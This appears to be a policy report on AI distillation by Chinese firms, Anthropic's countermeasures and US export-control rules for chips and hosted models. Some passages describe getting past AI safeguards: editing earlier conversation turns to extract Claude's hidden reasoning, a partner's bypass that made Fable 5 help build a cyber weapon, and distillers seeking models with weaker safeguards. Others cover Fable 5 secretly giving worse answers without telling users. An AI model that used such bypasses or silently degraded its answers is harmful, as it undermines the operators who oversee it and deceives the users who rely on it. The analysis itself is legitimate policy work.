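Two of Anthropic's countermeasures caused trouble because it didn't tell customers about them. The first was in Claude Fable 5. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* summarizes Anthropic's June 9 document describing the model. Anthropic made Fable 5 give worse help with some work on building frontier AI models, such as designing chips or the systems that train models, and would not tell users when this happened. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

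Researchers objected that Anthropic was sabotaging their work. Although 99.97 percent of traffic was unaffected, a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether Fable 5 was unable to do better or Anthropic was holding it back. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed the policy on June 11, two days after the launch. *Anthropic s'excuse* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the company apologized and promised to be more open about such restrictions.

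The second countermeasure was a concealed check that Anthropic added to Claude Code in March 2026. It looked for signs that a user was in China and sent the result to the company. After an outside programmer found it, an Anthropic engineer called it an experiment against unauthorized resellers and distillation, and said that stronger protections had since replaced it, according to The Decoder. The programmer called the check a violation of users' trust and thought that skilled attackers could easily get around it. If so, it mainly caught people who weren't trying hard to hide. Anthropic promised to remove it in the next release.

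Opinion outside China was milder. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* found that users of an online forum about Claude broadly considered the check reasonable, if sneaky. But The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026) reports that Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code. They had apparently been using it even though Anthropic's terms already barred them, so Alibaba's ban helped enforce those terms.

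Secrecy helps against distillation because a distiller that doesn't know which answers Anthropic has degraded may train its model on them instead of throwing them away. The US agencies accept this reasoning. Three months after the Fable 5 affair, their advisory recommended that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation. Anthropic could follow that advice with less backlash if it altered answers only for accounts it had strong evidence against, because its Fable 5 limits depended on the subject of a request, and honest researchers ask about the same subjects.

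### The October safeguards

Anthropic has since worked harder to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Distillers especially want the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because a weaker model can learn the method from it as well as the result. Claude now gives only a summary of that reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a method attackers had used to get Claude to reveal its full reasoning.

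Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, estimates from early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same estimate as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens distillers were extracting.

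This approach doesn't require Anthropic to know who the customer is. It works the same way on honest, stolen and reseller accounts, which is a large advantage over an ownership test when the customer is lying. But it doesn't stop a barred company from using Claude to write software.

The estimate covers only the extraction that Anthropic detects, so it would also show an improvement if a distiller found a method that Anthropic hadn't noticed. Even a true cut of 90 percent might leave a large distiller with plenty of exchanges. A tenth of Alibaba's 151 million would be about 15 million, more than MiniMax collected in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A cut of 99 percent would be a much more serious obstacle, leaving Alibaba with about 1.5 million.

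### China's action against the resellers

The Chinese government has its own reasons to dislike transfer stations, because they send Chinese users' data abroad through businesses it hasn't approved. Anthropic's September report gives examples of what can leak. Engineers working for a city police force in China sent requests to DeepSeek, which forwarded them to Claude, and an engineer at a large state-owned company exposed working passwords in the same way through Moonshot.

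In May 2026 ChinaTalk judged that Beijing was not especially motivated to limit its developers' access to US models. Beijing's position soon hardened, and on June 8 the Ministry of State Security warned developers that transfer stations could leak or illegally trade their data (Jiang 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

By early August several relay stations had stopped or reduced their connections to GPT and Claude. The Epoch Times' *中共封杀海外AI中转站 运营者称遭警察传唤* (2026) cites a screenshot of a group chat in which one operator said that Hangzhou police had summoned and disciplined him and given him a deadline to remove platforms that lacked a business license. The Epoch Times is strongly hostile to the Chinese government, and a chat screenshot is weak evidence for a national campaign. The service interruptions are easier to believe, since customers would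 have noticed them.

The trade continued despite whatever happened in August. Team Cymru recorded the 14 terabytes of uploads late that month. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) described a rapidly expanding market on October 5, and news reports that month also covered the Beijing building with six sellers. If China's police can't or won't close down sellers in a Beijing office block, a US rule is unlikely to do it from abroad.

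### Which leak is larger

Displacement and evasion are hard to compare because they leave different kinds of evidence. Anthropic can count false accounts on its own systems, but it can't see what a refused customer buys from Google. No seller appears to have published its revenue from Chinese-controlled customers. The long list of distillation campaigns may therefore make evasion look larger than it is.

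Dollar values allow a rough comparison between business that moved to rival sellers and access through resellers and false accounts. Anthropic expected its ownership test to cost it a few hundred million dollars, which is the most that could have moved to other sellers at the time. Some of that money went to Chinese models or was no longer spent at all. The 190 million exchanges in the September report would be worth $19 million if the standard price were 10 cents each, or $190 million if it were $1. Use by other transfer station customers would add to that. These estimates are so wide that either route could be the larger one.

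A freight company in Singapore with a Chinese parent has little reason to use a false name when OpenAI may accept its real one, so companies like that would probably switch to a rival seller rather than open a false account. A developer that wants to train a competing model has to hide its purpose from every US seller, because they all object to distillation. Requiring OpenAI and Google to adopt an ownership test would end their sales to the freight company but affect the developer much less, because it is already breaking their rules.

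Barred developers kept coming back to Claude even though other US models were available, possibly because Claude was better at what they wanted to copy. MiniMax rushed to use a new Claude model when it came out, which suggests that it couldn't easily replace Claude. Ant could presumably have applied to OpenAI or Google through its Singapore entity, as Alibaba's subsidiary did, but it gave its staff Claude. This supports the argument that a leading developer's refusal would hurt barred companies if the developer could enforce it.

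Low prices weaken that inference. A customer who can get Claude for a tenth of the standard price may choose it over a rival that is nearly as good. The US agencies also describe companies collecting answers from four US developers at once rather than choosing one, so their return to Claude may show only that Anthropic hadn't made Claude expensive enough for them to stop using it.

Zhipu's behavior shows that when a seller makes evasion harder on one model, barred customers can move to a competitor's model or to the seller's own older ones. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, then gave up because Fable's safeguards had spoiled the results. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another US developer's leading model, specifically because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

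A rule based on ownership would not have stopped Zhipu, because the company never asked for permission. A common standard for safeguards against distillation might have stopped it, if the standard also covered older models still on sale. If Anthropic's October safeguards work as well as it believes, the other US developers should expect more distillation traffic, and they would be the ones able to see it.

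## What government rules require of cloud hosts

Cloud hosts and resellers deal directly with many customers that Anthropic can't identify, so US officials have tried since 2021 to make hosts find out who is renting from them. As of December 2026, US hosts have no general duty to do so. The Commerce Department proposed one in 2024 but appears never to have finalized it, and a bill to give BIS power over cloud services has passed only the House. The BIS rule of November 2026 is in force, but it works through licenses for chips going to data centers abroad.

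| | Customer identification proposal | Remote Access Security Act | November 2026 chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | US hosts and their foreign resellers | Nobody, until BIS writes rules under it | Chip exporters and data centers abroad |
| Main duty | Identify foreign customers and report large training runs | Get a license where BIS requires one | Get a license before chips go to a covered use |
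| Threshold | None for identification, 10²⁶ operations for reports | None in the bill | 12,000,000 TPP |
| Largest civil penalty, before inflation | $250,000 or twice the transaction's value | $300,000 or twice the transaction's value | $300,000 or twice the transaction's value |
| Status in December 2026 | Proposed only | House passed it, Senate apparently has not | In force since November 19 |

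Under all three, a willful violation could also bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

### The customer identification proposal

Commerce published its proposal on January 29, 2024, under two executive orders. Donald Trump's Executive Order 13984, signed on January 19, 2021, directed Commerce to make US hosts verify the identity of their foreign customers, because foreign hackers had been renting American servers under false names. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, added a requirement that hosts report foreign customers who train large AI models.

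A host would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, postal address, email address, telephone number and source of payment, along with the IP addresses used to access the account. A company would also have had to name its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25 percent of it or exercise substantial control over it. The duty had no minimum rental size, so a host would have had to collect the same information from a customer renting one cheap server as from one renting a thousand chips.

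The proposal's definition of an owner was better suited to finding hackers than to finding Chinese-controlled companies. Suppose a Singapore subsidiary belongs to a publicly traded group in Hangzhou with thousands of shareholders. No individual owns 25 percent of it, so the host might record only the executives who run it. The file might omit the parent company's name unless the host asked for more than the proposal required.

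Foreign resellers of US cloud services would also have needed customer identification programs. AWS, for example, would have had to ensure that a Malaysian company reselling its capacity verified its customers' identities, and to drop the reseller if it refused. The rule would not have applied to a Malaysian host renting out its own chips, because the proposal covered only services that originated with US hosts.

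A host would also have had to report, within 15 days, a foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Commerce was to decide which models counted. Until it did, Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on a very large cluster of chips. A host could estimate the number of operations from how many chips the customer used and for how long.

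Most of the proposal would only have produced information. The exception was its "special measures", which would have let Commerce prohibit or restrict accounts held by particular foreign persons, or by people in a particular country, after finding that they were a significant source of malicious cyber activity. Commerce could perhaps have used this power against customers in mainland China, but it would have had more trouble using it against a law-abiding Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

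The checks would probably have missed model access too. The proposal defined IaaS as a service on which customers can run software they choose. Sending prompts to Claude on Bedrock doesn't let customers do that, though the same AWS account may also give them access to rented servers, which would have triggered the checks.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. Executive Order 13984 remains in effect, so Commerce could still finish the rules on identity checks and special measures, but it has shown little sign of wanting to.

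However, BIS has since added a similar duty to some export licenses. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. The Federal Register notice requires the recipient to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that applicants must give BIS a list of the intended IaaS users from China and seven other places. A company in Shenzhen that imports H200s and rents them out may therefore have to identify its users to the US government, while a host renting out the same chips in Virginia has no comparable duty.

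### The Remote Access Security Act

Export control law lets BIS require licenses for exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. The bill defines remote access broadly as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, including the internet or a cloud service, from a different location than the item's. If an engineer in Hangzhou logs in to chips in Virginia, no chip has moved, and BIS has historically not treated the login as an export. Under the bill, BIS could require a license for it.

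The bill responds to what Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) calls a perceived "cloud loophole", which became more conspicuous as BIS tightened its chip controls. The bill would not restrict rentals by itself, because BIS would still have to decide which customers need a license and how much computing power they can use without one. Such licensing rules would probably bring back customer checks. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) tells companies to expect to need customer verification and records of individual transactions.

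The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, as backers of the Senate version, S. 3519. The Senate appears not to have voted on the bill by early December. An earlier version, which the House passed in September 2024, expired when that Congress ended. The current one will expire on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate acts first.

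### How the November 2026 rule works

Without waiting for the new power, BIS based *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50) on its existing power over the physical chip. A new part of the EAR, § 744.24, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China.

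BIS will review license applications case by case, so the rule is not a flat ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

The rule can also apply after delivery. Suppose a host in Johor, Malaysia, buys 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for European customers, and a year later wants to rent 800 of them to a group headquartered in Hangzhou. The chips stay in the same racks, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Malaysia, so the host must get a license before renting them out. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a host that had no part in the original sale. If the host knows about the prohibited use, it also can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of US parts.

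BIS gave data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies 90 days from November 19 to get a license, so the deadline is February 17, 2027. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS is less sure of its power to punish an existing service, which doesn't transfer any chips, than of its power to block future shipments. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

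The threat to future shipments of Nvidia chips may matter more to a host than the fine does. Suppose, using invented prices and odds, that the 800 chips in Johor cost $30,000 each, or $24 million in total. A penalty of twice that would be $48 million, and with a one-in-four chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be $12 million. At $2 per chip per hour, the host would earn about $14 million a year from the Hangzhou group, so it might be willing to risk the fine.

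Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face a further restriction because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Nearly every buyer there now needs a license for advanced chips, whoever its customers are. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements.

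### The threshold in chips

The rule takes effect above 12,000,000 TPP, a measure that BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defined for single chips as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, the basic step in AI calculations. The formula doubles it because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the formula uses the one that gives the highest result.

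Manufacturers already count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the TPP of a chip is simply its advertised speed times the bit length. (The advertised speed must leave out a shortcut called sparsity, which skips some of the calculations.) Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A January 2025 White House estimate for an earlier rule gives almost the same conversion. It equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 TPP each, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. A single H100 is also far above the threshold at which BIS controls a chip. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* gives that threshold as 4,800 TPP, or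 1,600 TPP for chips with high performance relative to their area.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

As chips improve, the same threshold covers smaller clusters. But TPP can overstate the improvement. The B300 gets its high score from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more for running models than for training them. In 16-bit arithmetic, 201 B300s have roughly a third less computing power than 758 H100s.

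A customer just below the threshold can still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 or distill a US model into a smaller one. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 758 H100s would take about five months to supply that many hours. Running at 40 percent of its top speed, the same cluster would take more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. The November rule therefore applies to much smaller operations than the 2024 reporting proposal did.

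BIS adds up the computing power in a single data center or across "linked data centers", which are facilities that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Johor host splits the Hangzhou group's 800 chips equally between two sites, each supplies about 6.3 million TPP. The host needs a license if the sites are linked, because together they supply about 12.7 million, but apparently not otherwise. A Chinese company that rents 2,100 H100s, 700 from each of three unconnected hosts, would also seem to stay below the threshold.

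The rule is less clear on whether computing power provided to several small customers is added together. BIS refers in one place to providing computing power to "an entity" and in another to "companies". If a host rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, no customer comes near the threshold, but together they exceed it. Morrison Foerster advises hosts with several sites to consider keeping computing power for Chinese-headquartered customers separate from the rest. It also names the threshold and how computing power is added up as key issues for public comments.

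### Ownership and knowledge

The November rule starts with where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, rather than with an ownership percentage as Anthropic's test does. The rule therefore avoids some of the arithmetic for Lantern, the invented freight-software company, because the Hangzhou group is probably still Lantern's ultimate parent when the group's indirect stake falls to 48 percent.

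The ultimate parent of a joint venture is harder to identify. If a Hangzhou group and a Japanese company each own half of a business in Singapore, it may have two ultimate parents, or none. Lawyers have asked about this since BIS first used the phrase in 2023, but BIS has not answered. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items to Country Group* notes that guidance from May 2026 arguably prolonged the debate by referring to entities with ultimate parent "companies", in the plural.

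BIS also expects chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. A 20 percent Chinese stake might not require a license, but the supplier is supposed to find it and consider whether it gives the shareholder control.

As in BIS's 2009 opinion, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer knowledge from evidence that a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided them, so an exporter that never asks who will use 2,000 chips in Johor can't safely plead ignorance. If it asks, checks the documents and is told a convincing lie, it has a good defense, because the standard covers only what a company knew or avoided knowing.

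This makes the rule work much better against careless sellers than against skilled deception. A shell company like the one behind MiniMax's reseller could also rent chips, but it would struggle to do so at scale. A new company with no known business that suddenly wants 758 H100s looks much stranger than a new Claude account.

### Chips in the United States and access to models

The November rule appears not to cover chips inside the US. Its text refers to data centers "wherever located", but the license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Nvidia's delivery of a chip to a data center in Virginia is none of these, even if a company in Hangzhou then rents the chip. In its summary, BIS describes the rule as applying to "overseas data centers".

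The rule therefore narrows the loophole for clouds in third countries but leaves the one for clouds in the US, both of which the Carnegie Endowment described in May 2026. A group that loses access to 5,000 H100s in Malaysia could ask to rent 5,000 from a host in Virginia. That rental would still need no license under BIS's 2009 opinion, but the Remote Access Security Act would remove this obstacle to requiring one. The US gap arguably matters less because American courts and investigators can reach the host and its records, though without an identification rule those records may not show who the customer really is.

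A Chinese-headquartered customer might also use Claude or GPT hosted in a Singapore data center that contains covered chips. The rule refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" such a customer, and every model answer uses some computing power. BIS is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them. Someone could therefore read the rule as covering model access, although BIS's explanation does not mention selling answers from a hosted model.

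Even on that reading, few customers would use enough computing power to reach the threshold. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million requests a day. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long and one H100 could produce 1,000 tokens a second, Alibaba would have needed about 70 chips, less than a tenth of the threshold. It would still have fallen below the threshold if the real figures differed by several times. In practice, the rule covers access to computing power but almost no access to models. The US government tried a more direct approach in its June 2026 directive to Anthropic.

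### Industry objections

Much of the criticism concerns information that companies may be unable to get. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), which discusses another BIS ownership rule, says no commercial screening tool can add up stakes held by companies on different US lists. It also warns that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may bar companies from collecting the ownership data BIS wants.

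The November rule reduces the first problem by applying only to large customers. At $2 per chip per hour, 758 H100s bring in about $13 million a year, so even a $4,500 review, the top of the range banks reported, would be a trivial expense. A host with 500 small customers and no large Chinese one has much less to fear from this rule than from the 2024 proposal, though it may still need to watch for small Chinese customers who together exceed the threshold.

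Money doesn't solve the legal conflict, though the European part may be narrow. European privacy law protects information about living people, so it mostly doesn't cover records of a Hangzhou company owning a Singapore one, but it could apply when the owner is a person. The Chinese law is a bigger problem because a company that carries out foreign restrictions against Chinese firms can face claims in China. A host with no business in China can probably ignore that risk, but a global cloud company may not be able to.

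One objection to the restriction on five countries is that it treats local hosts unfairly. A Singaporean host with no Chinese customers now needs a license for each purchase of advanced chips, while a US competitor in Singapore can avoid one by meeting the reporting conditions. BIS justifies the restriction by the risk of diversion, and it can more easily question and punish companies that have an American parent. But the rule also gives American hosts an advantage in one of the fastest-growing markets for data centers, and it may lead local hosts to consider Chinese chips.

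The exemption for recommender systems creates a different difficulty because it depends on what the chips are used for as well as how many there are. A Chinese retailer could rent 3,000 H100s for product recommendations and train a language model on them at night, and the host might see only that the chips were busy. The host could require monitoring in the contract, but this would reduce privacy and take engineering work. Without the exemption, Chinese retailers and social media companies would need licenses for an ordinary commercial use that BIS considers much less dangerous.

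BIS defends the rule as a "logical extension" of earlier controls. Selling an advanced chip to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world already required a license, so it made little sense to let the same company rent the chip without restriction. This argument is strong, but it would be stronger if BIS treated rentals inside the US the same way.

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect before anyone outside the government could comment. Companies have until January 19, 2027, to send comments, and BIS may revise the rule afterwards.

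### How long the rules last

Several recent US rules on AI exports lasted only months or never took effect, although binding rules are supposed to be more dependable than company promises. The most ambitious was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies would have faced few limits, most countries would each have had a quota, and countries such as China would have remained largely shut out.

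Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the standard quota as 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double the quota by giving the US certain assurances. Small buyers had an exception for up to 26.9 million TPP a year. The rule also created the first US export control on the weights of advanced AI models. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

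Chip companies and US allies protested. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and BIS promised a replacement. But the old text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed most of it, including the control on model weights. BIS kept a few parts, among them an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.

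The delay left it unclear whether an older license requirement still applied, which BIS probably didn't intend. Since November 17, 2023, companies had needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company in any country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. BIS then said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later, on May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the older requirement still applied. Hogan Lovells adds that data centers that had received chips without a necessary license could keep using them until further notice.

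So a seller in Singapore could have spent a year unsure whether it was breaking the law, and then learned that the customer could keep the chips anyway. BIS may have had little choice, since forcing data centers to switch off chips in bulk would have hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. But sellers that turned away Chinese subsidiaries during that year may have lost business unnecessarily.

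The Affiliates Rule was in effect for an even shorter time. Of the government's rules, it came closest to Anthropic's percentage test. On September 29, 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic announced its policy, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies. Before that, a listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and US exporters could often sell to the subsidiary until BIS listed it too.

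The rule adds stakes together, so if two listed groups each own 30 percent of a company, their combined 60 percent brings it under the restrictions that apply to them. Anthropic's announcement leaves this case open. But the rule applies only to companies owned by groups on the Entity List and other lists of restricted parties, and most Chinese companies are not on any of these lists.

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on November 10, 2025, six weeks after issuing it. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) says the suspension followed trade talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, in which China agreed to suspend new restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026, unless BIS extended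 it. In August 2026, Parker Poe was still telling companies to prepare for the rule's return.

Neither reversal shows that the rule had failed to restrict anyone. The Diffusion Rule never had a chance to work, and the Affiliates Rule had hardly begun to. The government dropped the Diffusion Rule because of pressure from industry and allies, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule for at least a year in exchange for concessions from China. Both rules were also unusually broad. The Diffusion Rule affected chip buyers in almost every country, and the Affiliates Rule affected exporters of almost every kind of product.

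Narrower controls on advanced chips for China have lasted longer. BIS introduced them in October 2022, expanded them a year later, and has kept most of them under a president from the other party. The January 2026 decision to allow more H200 sales loosened them considerably, but sellers still need licenses. Judging by that record, the part of the November rule on data centers for Chinese-headquartered companies has a fair chance of lasting. The license requirement for Singapore, Brazil and the other three countries looks more vulnerable because it angers governments the US wants as customers and partners.

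China may again give the US a reason to trade the rule away. On November 17, 2026, its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the US acted unilaterally, according to *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026). BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Backing from the White House and Treasury may protect the rule from lobbying by chip companies. But Treasury has also helped lead trade talks with China, so it would be well placed to offer the rule as a concession.

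BIS can make such changes easily because ECRA exempts it from the usual requirement to give public notice and consider comments before changing a regulation, and sharply limits court challenges. BIS could therefore put the November rule into force within days of announcing it, and can suspend it just as fast. The Remote Access Security Act would not change this, because it gives BIS a power without requiring BIS to use it. For a more durable rule, Congress would have to write the restriction itself into law, with a threshold that BIS could update as chips improve.

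Anthropic's ownership test took effect in September 2025, and Anthropic tightened it in November 2026. The test has stayed in force more than a year longer than the Affiliates Rule did. This is a small sample, and Anthropic could drop the test at any time without anyone's approval.

Frequent reversals also make hosts less willing to prepare. Suppose a system for tracing ownership costs $1 million to build, and breaking the rule would cost a host an expected $400,000 a year. The system pays for itself if the rule lasts three years, but not if it lasts two. A host that remembers the Diffusion Rule might sensibly wait until February 2027 to see whether the rule survives, and keep renting to its existing customers.

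## Whether the law can control the use of a model

The November 2026 chip rule restricts almost no use of hosted models. Five months earlier, the US Commerce Department had tried to control such use directly by requiring a license before any foreign national could use two of Anthropic's models. The order followed a report that someone had found a way around one model's safeguards. It was not aimed at China and did not depend on who owned the customer. But Commerce would probably rely on much the same legal power to bar Chinese-controlled companies from Claude or GPT, and lawyers doubt that it has that power.

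### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work on software security.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. In it, he told Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, according to a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter and carried by News Times (2026). The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

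Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. An imperfect check would have been legally dangerous. If 200 million people used Fable 5 and half of them were foreign, a check that caught 99 percent of the foreigners would still have left a million people using the model without a license.

The public knows about the government's concern mainly from people involved in the dispute. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made a cyber weapon operable. Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, had uncovered only minor, known weaknesses, and amounted to asking the model to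 read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. If these results are right, withholding Fable 5 denied attackers very little of what Amazon had demonstrated. They don't rule out that another bypass would have unlocked something more dangerous.

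Concern about China may also have played a part. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials worried that a China-linked group had access to Mythos and might have distilled it. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company.

### How the order ended

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 it sent a second letter allowing listed trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a license. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that the letter left out Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all the trusted partners were American. Users in allied countries remained shut out, including Britain's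 AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models when it lost access.

On June 30 Commerce dropped the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for harmful content. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to test powerful new models and their safeguards, to warn it quickly about serious bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also agreed to work toward a voluntary industry security standard.

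Even so, Fortune (2026) described the possibility of another shutdown as a risk hanging over Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, extended the threat to other developers at a House hearing in July. An executive order of June 2 had asked developers to show the government new frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Kessler's threat makes this scheme only partly voluntary. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next developer didn't volunteer, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

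### The powers Commerce cited

Lutnick's June letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice from BIS that a company now needs a license for a specified transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop US companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it publishes a broader rule. Lutnick's letter instead applied to every foreign national.

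Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for finding such a risk, but it knows of no precedent for using this power against every foreigner. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can buy access through a reseller in any country. That is a fair reason to cover Singapore or Japan, but it hardly explains a ban on Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company could identify.

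The other ground is a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a June 18 letter, four House members, two from each party, questioned whether Commerce had followed the steps the section requires and asked about interagency consultation and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler said in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters didn't need one. His answer may hold for § 744.22, but it doesn't settle what § 4817 requires.

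Both powers require an export. If giving a person access to a hosted model exports nothing, neither power covers it, even if the risk of misuse is serious.

### Whether a prompt and an answer are an export

Under the EAR, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Commerce therefore had to say what the model was needed for, and according to Mayer Brown, it didn't do so in the letter. The government had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Commerce never enforced, covered only model weights.

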